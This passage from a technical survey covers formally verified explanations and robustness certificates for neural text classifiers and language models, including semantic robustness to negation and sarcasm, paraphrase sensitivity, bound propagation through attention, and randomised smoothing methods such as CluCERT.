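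Bassan and colleagues also checked anchors for 100 images from each dataset, and found that 25 per cent were sufficient for the digits, 3 per cent for the photographs and 17 per cent for the traffic signs. Anchors did badly here even though altered pixels cannot fall between words, so points that match no text are probably not the only reason they did badly on reviews.

Their one language test used the sentence-classification benchmark from the verification competition. Explanations took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.71 and contained 6.67 features on average. Each feature is a component of a vector that represents the whole sentence, so although the explanation is provably sufficient, it does not show which words mattered.

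### Freeing many features at once

*FAME* reduces the number of checks by using linear bounds that a verifier computes for the network. These bounds assign each feature a worst-case contribution. Unlike the network's real scores, these contributions can be added up, as the drops were in the three-word example, so any group of features can vary safely if their total is less than the margin.

In the example, the margin is 2.0. Freeing the words in order of their contributions, smallest first, uses 0.3 for "truly" and 0.4 for "film". The remaining 1.3 is too little to free "wonderful" as well. A single calculation replaces a series of checks. In a real network, the bounds are tighter when fewer features vary, so FAME first limits how many features may change, frees a group, and then recomputes the bounds.

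For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME found explanations with 322 features on average in 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses Marabou, took 185 seconds and kept 338 features. On a fully connected network for the same images, FAME was again faster but kept more features than VeriX+, 333 against 313. FAME also produced explanations on CIFAR-10 for a residual network, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. Because its bounds can be loose, FAME may keep features that the explanation doesn't need, unless an exact verifier checks them afterwards.

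*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* covers the largest of these image networks, with 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs. Proving that an explanation has no superfluous features requires a counterexample for every feature in it, so earlier methods could do this only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Under the standard definition of an explanation, computing one for the large network took about four hours per digit. The explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so many may have stayed in only because it ran out of time.

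The paper's own method, FaVeX, lets such undecided pixels vary in later searches. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and FaVeX found them for 207 of 457 pixels in 74 minutes (all these figures are averages over three images). But each counterexample may also change undecided pixels, so it does not prove that the explanation needs the pixel being tested. An explanation that covers more than half of an image is also hard to interpret, even if it is proven sufficient.

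### Guarantees from sampling

Some researchers accept weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger models, including language models. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, proved that certain forms of stability hold if a classifier's output changes slowly enough as one hides parts of the input. They developed a smoothing method that makes any classifier meet this condition, and tested it on vision and language models.

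Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, note that such methods need heavy smoothing and often give overly cautious guarantees. They replaced the strict requirement with a probability that the prediction stays the same, which they estimate by sampling. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the network. By a standard inequality in statistics, 1,060 independent samples are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. However, a probability close to 1 still allows exceptions, as does the precision of an anchor.

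### Proofs about parts of a transformer

Explanations can also identify a part of the network, rather than a set of input words, that is enough to produce a behaviour. Such a part is called a circuit. Researchers usually identify circuits by switching off components and observing the effect on examples, which does not prove that the circuit works for other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs.

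In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied solvers to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, Somani verified a circuit with three connections on all 128 possible inputs.

Somani then turned to a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Checking its original attention mechanism was impractical because attention multiplies varying quantities by one another. Somani therefore trained a version with simpler components, removed its normalisation steps and replaced selected attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, with short symbolic programs. The final circuit has three connections and one such program. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts,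 a solver confirmed in 67 seconds that:

- the circuit always chooses the correct quotation mark;
- changes to irrelevant content do not affect the choice;
- removing any one of the three connections changes the choice for 640 prompts;
- the choice stays the same if every component of the vector just before the output layer moves by up to 0.01.

For the last property, Somani gets a radius by dividing a margin by a sum of absolute weights, as in the earlier example with "good". The smallest radius over all prompts was 0.0151. The radius applies to a vector inside the model, after most of the processing, so it does not certify robustness to replacing words in the prompt.

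These proofs apply to the modified model and the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The approach also worked poorly on a similar task with brackets, where the only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

Even for quotation marks, the model can produce the correct answer without the circuit. Before installing the programs, Somani switched off the two attention heads selected for the task, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly.

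## Is stability under small vector changes the robustness that language needs?

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska criticised the notion of robustness behind most of the certificates described so far. A classifier can be stable under every small vector change around "the movie was good" and still label "it is false that the movie is good" as positive. They proposed measuring how well a classifier handles a particular linguistic phenomenon, such as negation.

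### Regions and words

The usual definition has two versions. A classifier *f* has local continuous robustness at an embedded text *x* if

for every *x′* in Ball(*x*, ε): *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Almost none of the points in the ball match a text. Local discrete robustness makes the same demand only of the points that do:

for every *x′* in Ball(*x*, ε) ∩ *E*(*V*)^*m*: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *V* is the vocabulary, *E* is the embedding, and *E*(*V*)^*m* is the set of all *m*-word texts in vector form.

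Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because every text in the ball is one of its points. The reverse is false, as the earlier two-dimensional example with "good" shows. The score reached zero at a point 0.3 away from "good", but the nearest word that changed the class, "odd", was 0.4 away. At ε = 0.35, the only other words in the ball are "fine" and "tolerable", and both leave the prediction positive. The classifier is therefore discretely robust at that radius but not continuously robust.

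La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that a single unsafe point that matches no word can limit what a verifier can certify. The ball extends equally in all directions, so it has to stop at the nearest unsafe point, even if all the words farther out in other directions are harmless. Cutting the radius from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves 56 per cent of a square's area, but less than a millionth of a 50-dimensional cube's volume.

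Despite this objection, continuous certificates are still valid for every word in the region, though the region may contain fewer words than it could. Methods based on lists of synonyms, such as TextVerifier, avoid this problem, but the remaining objections apply to them too.

### What word swaps leave out

Both definitions compare texts word by word. Robustness around "the movie was good" can cover "the film was nice", but not "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion. Even if a filler word gave the two texts the same length, a ball large enough to include the paraphrase would have to let "movie" move as far as "enjoyable" and "good" as far as the filler. In an embedding such as GloVe, a ball that large would almost certainly also contain "the movie was bad", for which the prediction should change.

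La Malfa and Kwiatkowska add that rare words and constructions make up a considerable share of ordinary language, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A classifier will therefore often receive phrasings that don't closely resemble anything in its test set.

Their other objection is that a word swap may change the correct label, as happened in the Oxford group's measurements when "gratifying" replaced "horrible". This matters especially for training, because a network trained to give one answer throughout a region that contains both "good" and "bad" has to ignore a difference that the task depends on. In their tests with fully connected networks, accuracy on film reviews was lower when training enforced stability over a larger radius.

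### Robustness to a linguistic rule

Their alternative starts from an oracle, an idealised judge that correctly labels every text belonging to a task and rejects all others. An oracle for film reviews would label "the movie was not good" as negative and reject a recipe for mushroom risotto.

A linguistic rule *R* takes a text *s* and produces a set *S′* of new texts that show some phenomenon. It may add, remove or replace words, and it may change the correct label, but the oracle has to accept every text it produces. Write *p* for the classifier's performance on the task, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and *p′* for its performance on texts from *S′*. The classifier is semantically robust to the rule at *s*, with tolerance τ, if

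E[*p′*] ≥ *p* − τ

where E is the average over texts drawn from *S′*. It is semantically robust in general if this holds across a test set.

One such rule is shallow negation, which reverses the sentiment of a text without nesting one negation inside another. From "the movie was good" it can produce:

- "the movie was not good"
- "a bad film"
- "it is false that the movie is good"

It cannot produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", where the two negations cancel out. All three new texts are negative, so a classifier that keeps its original answer gets all of them wrong. Under the usual definition, though, an unchanged answer counts as a success.

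Suppose a classifier labels the first two texts correctly but calls the third positive because it contains "good". Its accuracy is 2/3. Random guessing gives 1/2 on a two-class task, so an accuracy of *a* means a performance of 2*a* − 1, which is 1/3 here. If the same classifier is right on 90 per cent of ordinary reviews, then *p* is 0.8, and the condition holds only if τ is at least 0.47. A τ that large would allow the classifier to lose more than half of its performance, so in practice it fails the test.

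La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that discrete robustness is a special case, in which the rule replaces words with their neighbours in the ball. The two match exactly only if *p* = 1, τ = 0 and the correct label is the same for every text in the ball. Otherwise the average allows some errors. Continuous robustness cannot be written as a linguistic rule, because rules produce texts and most points in a ball do not correspond to any text.

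### The 2022 experiments

To test whether ordinary training produces semantic robustness, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 networks of each of four types on SST-2, the two-class set of film reviews. The types were fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and networks with self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate the words of a text to one another. Each network had about 40,000 parameters and took 25 words as input. All four types averaged about 90 per cent accuracy on the test set.

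The tests covered negation, sarcasm and mixed sentiment (praise and criticism in one sentence with a clear overall verdict). Some test sentences came from a collection of difficult examples that Barnes and colleagues published in 2019. The others came from templates, which are sentences with slots for interchangeable words. One template, labelled positive, is "This [genre] movie is not [intensifier] [negative adjective]", where the intensifier is a word such as "very".

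La Malfa and Kwiatkowska then retrained the networks with additional examples of each phenomenon from the collection by Barnes and colleagues. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the templates. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than the same type of network achieved under the other training.

| Phenomenon | Training | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Self-attention |
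|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | ordinary | 40.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Negation | with examples | 40.6 | 42.5 | 63.9* | 59.5* |
| Mixed sentiment | ordinary | 47.1 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.9 |
| Mixed sentiment | with examples | 49.1 | 52.7 | 63.6* | 56.2 |
| Sarcasm | ordinary | 51.4 | 46.8 | 55.8* | 52.4 |
| Sarcasm | with examples | 53.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 62.4* |

After ordinary training, none of the four types did much better than guessing on any of the phenomena. On negation they did slightly worse than guessing, probably because they relied on individual words and took "bad" in "not very bad" as a sign of a negative review. The additional examples helped LSTMs and self-attention networks with negation, but made LSTMs worse at sarcasm. The benefit depended on how heavily the examples counted in training. At a weight of 500 they had no effect, at 750 they produced the gains in the table,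 and at 1,000 or more the gains disappeared. This narrow range suggests the method would need retuning for every new phenomenon.

In a comparison of 30 ordinary networks with 30 trained on examples of negation, the second group was more accurate on unseen negated sentences (54.9 per cent against 49.2) but less accurate on the ordinary test set (88.4 per cent against 90.4).

BERT, a transformer that Google had pre-trained on a large amount of text, did much better on the templates. After further training on SST-2, its accuracy was 79.3 per cent for negation, 69.7 per cent for mixed sentiment and about 85 per cent for sarcasm, although its 90 per cent accuracy on ordinary reviews was no higher than the small networks'. Accuracy on a standard test set can therefore hide large differences in how well classifiers handle particular constructions.

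La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes from pre-training rather than depth. To check this, they trained a very deep LSTM without pre-training. It also reached 90 per cent on SST-2, but only 57.9 per cent on negation, 66.8 on mixed sentiment and 70 on sarcasm. The negation result supports their view. The evidence from mixed sentiment and sarcasm is weaker, because BERT scored only 60.2 and 71.1 per cent on these in the sentences by Barnes and colleagues.

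### Networks trained to be stable

The comparison most relevant to the argument is between ordinary networks and networks trained with interval bound propagation, which makes their predictions provably stable under small vector changes. If this stability helped with language, the networks trained this way should handle negation better. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy on the templates followed by the accuracy on the sentences by Barnes and colleagues, both in per cent.

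| Phenomenon and network | Ordinary | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3 / 63.0 | 38.5 / 64.6 | 42.5 / 61.5 |
| Negation, convolutional | 37.5 / 45.5 | 49.5* / 50.8 | 47.2* / 43.2 |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1* / 69.8 | 29.2 / 72.1 | 28.2 / 70.7 |
| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 47.6 / 55.1 | 54.0 / 45.9 | 44.9 / 55.1 |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4 / 71.3* | 43.3 / 55.8 | 44.1 / 52.2 |
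| Sarcasm, convolutional | 48.0* / 30.7 | 63.5 / 57.8 | 16.5 / 15.9 |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that the stable networks did about as well as the ordinary ones or worse. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but on the negation templates, interval training raised the accuracy of convolutional networks from 37.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent at the smaller radius and to 47.2 per cent at the larger one. Both gains are statistically significant.

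This probably does not mean that the networks had learned negation, since 49.5 per cent is what guessing would achieve. A network that reacted less strongly to words such as "bad" would rise towards 50 per cent even if it did not recognise "not". Part of the gain may also be chance variation between training runs, because ordinary convolutional networks scored 40.3 per cent on the same templates in the main comparison.

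The experiment also tests stability training only under very small changes. The embedding is about 3.17 across, so even a radius of 0.01 is only 0.3 per cent of its diameter. Training for such small changes may have little effect, good or bad, on how a model handles language. The results do not show a general linguistic benefit, but they leave open what effect stability over larger or better-chosen regions would have.

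### What the proposal gives up

The oracle in the definition cannot be computed, because a program that always gave the correct label would already solve the task. In practice, the people who write the templates choose the labels in advance, and some combinations of words don't fit their label. "This horror movie is not extremely bad" counts as positive, although many readers would call it lukewarm at best. A low score can therefore partly reflect disagreement with the template writer's labels.

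Templates also provide less variety than the number of texts suggests, because thousands of sentences may share a few structures. Both sarcasm templates that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska print are negative. If most of the others are too, a network that always gives the same answer would get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on the answer. That could explain why the accuracy of interval-trained convolutional networks on sarcasm had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points at the smaller radius.

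The results also depend on the test sentences. The same fully connected networks scored 40.3 per cent on the negation templates and 63.0 per cent on the negated sentences from Barnes and colleagues. For mixed sentiment, interval training appeared to hurt performance on the templates and help slightly on the other set. A claim that a classifier is robust to negation therefore means little unless it specifies the test sentences.

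Finally, semantic robustness is a form of evaluation, because it is an average over samples. A classifier with *p* = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.05 may have a performance of 0.75 on the new texts, which is an accuracy of 87.5 per cent, or 125 errors in 1,000 texts. As with anchors, an attacker can look for those errors. Semantic robustness is closer to what readers care about, but unlike a certificate, it does not give a guarantee for every member of a set.

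Requiring a correct answer for every text in *S′* could recover part of the guarantee. A template with ten options in each of three slots produces 1,000 sentences, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them in seconds. If all the answers are correct, this would prove that the classifier handles those sentences correctly, but not that it handles negation in general.

### Does a language model's grasp of grammar survive word swaps?

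In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa and colleagues applied a similar idea to the vectors inside a language model rather than to its predictions. Grammarians often draw a sentence as a tree, with the main verb usually at the root and every other word attached to the word it depends on. A probe is a separate network trained to recover information such as this tree from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in some form.

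They trained probes to reconstruct the tree, label each word's part of speech, find the root and estimate the tree's depth. The vectors came from GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word one fixed vector, and from BERT and RoBERTa, which compute a word's vector from its context. The sentences came from six English corpora with grammatical annotations.

To alter a sentence, a program replaced a few random words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It produced several versions and used a parser to pick one that changed many words but left the tree as intact as possible. La Malfa and colleagues generated several of these altered sentences for each original, kept the one on which the probe did worst, and averaged the loss over all sentences. The table shows the losses when up to two words changed, with the first three columns of figures in percentage points.

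| Vectors | Links in the tree | Root | Depth | Additional words with a wrong part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 24 | 44 | 27 | 6.5 |
| Word2Vec | 11 | 53 | 26 | 6.8 |
| BERT, last layer | 16 | 50 | 35 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 18 | 53 | 32 | 4.1 |

For vectors from deeper inside BERT, the losses reached 28 points for links and 61 points for the root. With three words changed, the probes got most of the links wrong. BERT and RoBERTa were about as fragile as the much simpler fixed vectors, except in labelling parts of speech. The altered sentences still stayed close to the originals in vector space, with an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.98. A small distance between vectors therefore does not guarantee that a probe will find the same grammar.

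But the swaps did not always preserve the grammar. "Drs. Ali work wonders" became "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", where a noun replaces the verb at the root of the tree. In another sentence, "Environment Canada" became "surround Canada". Such damage was rare on average, according to the parser, but choosing the version that most hurts the probe favours broken sentences. A probe that fails to find the original root in the first example may not be wrong.

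Some of the fragility also comes from the probes, which had about 10 million parameters each. With GloVe and Word2Vec, replacing two words changes only those two words' vectors, yet the probes mislabelled six or seven additional words. The information about the unchanged words was still there, so the probes must have failed to use it. With BERT and RoBERTa, every vector can change, so it is hard to separate the probes' failures from the effects of changes in the vectors.

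The study also casts some doubt on two common ways of adapting a model. Training BERT further on film reviews gradually reduced the grammatical information a probe could recover. Counter-fitting made GloVe worse at every grammatical task and did not make it less fragile.

### Negation and sarcasm in recent models

Negation still causes errors in models much larger than the classifiers of 2022. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and on the same questions with "not" inserted. The paper counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, so repeating the answer was always a mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent. The six open-weight models ranged from 28.9 to 62.6 per cent. Models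 repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. The figures therefore probably overstate how often negation causes trouble in normal use. Training can also reduce the weakness. Yoon and colleagues used a method that required a larger shift for more confident answers. It raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of changed answers from 58 to 97 per cent on the type of question used in training and from 47 to 85 per cent on five other sets.

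Incomplete sentences are a more natural test. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly open-weight models preferred the right word to a wrong one in sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a …". Six models preferred the right word in 92 to 97 per cent of sentences without negation, but in only 45 to 58 per cent of those with it. Negation moved the preference in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time, but in many cases later layers shifted it back towards words commonly associated with the topic, such as "bird" with "fly". Switching off the attention mechanism in those layers raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64 and 69 per cent.

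The form of a negation can matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the negation uses a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not", although the content is the same.

Progress on sarcasm is much clearer. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on invented social-media posts about research. One set contained 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them and GPT-5 Mini 99 per cent, but Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4 per cent. On a separate balanced set, the average model recognised 52 per cent of the sarcastic posts and more than 90 per cent of every other kind of post.

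The labels in this test come from a stand-in for the oracle. A post entered the set only if three stronger models agreed on its label, and two of those models had also generated the posts. Haman checked all the labels by hand, but sarcasm that the three models miss could not get into the test, so the near-perfect scores apply to clear cases.

Results on irony also depend on the instructions given to the model. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, found that asking an older model, gemini-1.5-flash, to reason step by step improved its detection of irony by up to 46 per cent.

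### Paraphrases, on average and in the worst case

Current language models can process paraphrases of any length, so researchers can now test rewordings that word swaps could not produce. The result depends heavily on whether they average over the paraphrases or require a correct answer to every one.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several versions of each question and used automatic checks to remove versions that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7 per cent on average across all versions. But it got 15 per cent of the problems right in one version and wrong in another.

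Averages can hide such changes. On a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B was 16.9 per cent accurate, whether measured on the original wording or by its most frequent result across the versions. The two results differed for 23 per cent of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

The gap is wider with more versions and freer changes. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on problems reworded in about 20 ways on average, for instance by adding a persona or reordering the text. On school mathematics, Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent with the original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2 per cent in every version.

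A model can score low in the strict sense even if it fails on few rewordings. If a model solves 93.4 per cent of the original problems and has an independent 4.4 per cent chance of failing on each of 20 rewordings, it would solve 0.934 × 0.956^20, or about 38 per cent, of the problems in all versions. A user who asks each question once would hardly notice these failures, but they rule out a guarantee for all wordings.

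Faulty rewordings also lower the strict score more, because a single one is enough to fail a problem. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases by Faghih and colleagues judged 92 to 98 per cent of them equivalent to the original. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to check that the answer stayed the same, and did not measure how well its judgements matched people's. In one of their examples, a rewording turned a statement about the thickness of some books into a question, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. That reply was correct if the rewording left out the thicknesses.

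Not every behaviour is sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that paraphrasing 262 decision problems produced no reliable change in how often four models prioritised a particular subject. This result is again an average, and according to the study, other rewordings could still have an effect.

Some researchers are looking for guarantees that lie between an average and a proof for every case. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, considered random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors and different formatting. Let *C* be the largest average shift that such changes cause in one of the model's internal scores, over *m* prompts, and let *V* be an upper limit on the variance of the shift. With probability at least 1 − φ, the score then moves by less than

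*C* + √(*Vm*/φ)

for all *m* prompts at once. For a single prompt with *C* = 0.2, *V* = 0.01 and φ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.65. If the model predicts "positive" whenever the score is above zero, a score of 0.7 is therefore safe with at least 95 per cent probability.

The formula also suggests subtracting a suitable constant from the score, which can reduce *C* without retraining the whole model. Unlike semantic robustness, this approach gives a bound for individual prompts. But the bound applies to randomly drawn changes, so it does not protect against someone who searches for the most damaging typing error.

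## Can word-level certificates reach transformers?

La Malfa and colleagues computed guaranteed explanations for networks with at most 20,000 parameters. BERT, which handled negation much better than the small classifiers, has about 110 million and is small by current standards. Other groups tried to close this gap, some by making the proofs work for transformers and others by accepting a weaker guarantee.

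### Training against synonym lists

In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues and, separately, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation to train text classifiers that withstand word substitutions. Their perturbation sets came from lists of permitted replacements instead of a radius. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent paper in the same line, defines such a set formally. Each word *w* has a synonym set S(*w*), which contains its nearest neighbours within a certain distance in the embedding space. The perturbation set of a text *w*₁ … *w*_N is then

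all texts *w′*₁ … *w′*_N with *w′*_i in S(*w*_i) ∪ {*w*_i}

To cover every combination at once, a program draws a box around each word and its synonyms, similar to the nearest-neighbour box, and passes these boxes through the network. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) build their boxes from up to eight neighbours per word in counter-fitted embeddings.

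As in Gowal and colleagues' work on images, the training loss includes the interval bound, so the network learns weights that make the bounds tight. The method is therefore of little use for a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

Casadio and colleagues report that the early networks had around 100,000 parameters, and that interval bounds become too loose to certify anything useful in deep networks, typically those with more than ten layers. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, each consisting of several steps.

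A synonym list also doesn't guarantee that a replacement leaves the correct answer unchanged. Jia's group tested their method on a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In this task, replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer, although the two words are closely related.

### Bounds that grow with the text

Long texts cause a separate problem for networks that read words in order, such as LSTMs, because the bounds can loosen with each step. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with a memory of two numbers. Each step rotates the memory, shrinks it by about 15 per cent and adds a small input, which can vary by up to ε. The true memory never moves more than 4.7ε from its original value, however long the text is. But the interval method encloses the possible values in an upright box, and it has to enlarge this box at each step because a rotated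 box does not fit into an upright one of the same size. After 50 words, the bound on how far each number can move is more than 22,000ε.

This does not happen in Mamba, a text model with a fixed-size memory and no self-attention. Each component of its memory is only multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, without rotation, so the recurrence adds no looseness of its own. Xie and Alanwar used this to certify the class of a document that follows any number of copies of a passage, even if each copy is changed differently. On one task, small models of a related type, minGRU, were more than 80 per cent accurate and kept nearly as many certificates as for the document alone. Mamba's accuracy was below 78 per cent in two of three training runs.

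### Products in self-attention

Transformers avoid this kind of recurrence, but self-attention is hard to bound for other reasons. For each word, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query of word *i* and the key of word *j* determine how much attention word *i* pays to word *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + … + *q*_d*k*_d) / √*d*

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for word *i* is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

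An ordinary layer multiplies its varying inputs by fixed weights, which linear bounds can represent exactly. Here, both factors of each product vary. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation to this case by placing one plane above each product and one below it, much as POPQORN does for LSTMs. Suppose *q* cannot be less than *q*_L and *k* cannot be less than *k*_L. Then (*q* − *q*_L)(*k* − *k*_L) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives the lower plane:

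*qk* ≥ *k*_L*q* + *q*_L*k* − *q*_L*k*_L

The gap between the product and the plane is exactly (*q* − *q*_L)(*k* − *k*_L), so it can be as large as the width of *q*'s range times the width of *k*'s range. With 64 products per score and ranges of width 0.2, the total gap is at most 64 × 0.04 / 8 = 0.32. With ranges of width 1, it can reach 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 0.32 changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 1.4, and an error of 8 changes it by a factor of almost 3,000.

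Softmax also makes the weights add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Bounds that treat each weight separately ignore this constraint. For example, if two words have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and separate bounds allow both to be 0.88 at once. The next step multiplies the weights by the value vectors, which also vary, and the whole calculation repeats in every layer.

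Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reduced the looseness of the products. The plane above is exact at one corner of the range and worst at the opposite corner. A second plane, built from the upper limits of *q* and *k*, has the reverse pattern. If both factors lie between −1 and 1, the two lower planes are

*a* = −*q* − *k* − 1 and *b* = *q* + *k* − 1

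Each of the two planes, *a* and *b*, is off by 4 at its worst corner. Taking the larger of the two at each point gives a much better bound, but the result is not a plane, and passing such bounds through many layers would take exponentially more time. Liu and colleagues therefore write this maximum as *a* + max(0, *b* − *a*), which contains an ordinary ReLU, and use known methods to choose a straight line below the ReLU. A line with slope 0 gives *a*, and one with slope 1 gives *b*. A slope of one half gives the horizontal plane at −1, which is never off by more than 2.

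One version of their tool chooses the slope by a simple rule, and the other searches for the best one. They tested ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 140 verification tasks each. The new bounds were tighter than those of Shi's method for most tasks, especially when the tool searched for the slope, but took longer to compute. The perturbation set was still a ball around the vectors of selected words, not a list of synonyms.

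In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead of boxes. Each point in a zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same number stay linked, so a zonotope preserves some of the dependence that a box loses. Casadio and colleagues report that DeepT certifies larger radii than Shi's method and works on much larger transformers, but they put both methods at only about a million parameters. Even α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, was limited to networks with tens of millions of parameters.

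Depth is an obstacle even for questions about actual tokens. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved for some prompts that a trained transformer's next token is the same whatever string fills a gap in the prompt. Their algorithm computes the most that any token's score can vary and checks that this is less than half the top token's lead. They tested it on a single-layer model and allowed only reorderings of a given string. The method extends to deeper models, but Stambler and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become too loose to be useful.

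### Voting over masked copies

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network by running the classifier on many copies of a text, each with a random selection of words hidden, and taking the majority vote. Changing a word can affect only the results for copies that show it. This holds however the classifier works, so the classifier can be any size and its weights can be secret.

If each copy of a ten-word sentence shows only two words, there are 45 ways to choose them, and 36 of these leave out any given word. A changed word is therefore visible with probability 1 − 36/45 = 0.2. If at least 75 per cent of the copies of the original sentence are classified as positive, at least 55 per cent must still be positive after one word is replaced. That is a majority, so replacing a single word cannot change the result.

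If two words are changed, 28 of the 45 choices leave out both, so the probability that at least one is visible is 1 − 28/45 ≈ 0.378. The positive share could then fall from 0.75 to 0.372, so the certificate fails.

| Changed words | Probability that at least one is visible | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | more than 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.378 | more than 0.878 |
| 3 | 0.533 | impossible |

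Hiding more words allows larger certificates but leaves the classifier with fewer words to use. If five of the ten words were visible, a changed word would appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not certify the prediction against a single changed word.

For this short sentence, a program could classify all 45 copies and obtain a proof, provided the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A 100-word review with ten visible words has about 17 trillion copies, so the program has to sample them. If 780 of 1,000 random copies are positive, the true share is at least 0.75 with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate is then statistical, and it applies to the majority vote, not to the classifier's answer for the full text.

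The guarantee covers any replacement, not just synonyms, so it is stronger than a certificate for a synonym list. But it also covers replacements that should change the answer, such as "awful" for "good".

Jiehang Zeng and colleagues introduced this kind of masking for text in 2021 and called it RanMASK. Other voting schemes sample synonyms instead of hiding words. Casadio and colleagues list smoothing experiments on transformers with around 100 million parameters as early as 2020 and around a billion by 2023.

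### CluCERT

Sentences with most of their words missing are hard to classify, so later methods fill the gaps. SelfDenoise asks a language model to do this. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replaced that step with a faster one and added a filter. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps only the most important ones.
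2. The program hides a random selection of these words and fills the gaps with similar words, mainly from the WordNet database.
3. It turns each resulting copy into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters and keeps only the copies in the largest cluster.
4. A language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program computes the certified number of word changes from the votes.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which they could only query. They tested 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 copies of each example. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table shows the average number of word changes certified.

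| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All methods used the same shortened texts. Clustering adds only about 0.1 words, so more of the improvement over SelfDenoise comes from the new way of filling gaps. It also made generating the copies about 6.8 times faster.

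These numbers may not be valid certificates. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text, and changing a word there may alter which words the language model selects in the first step.

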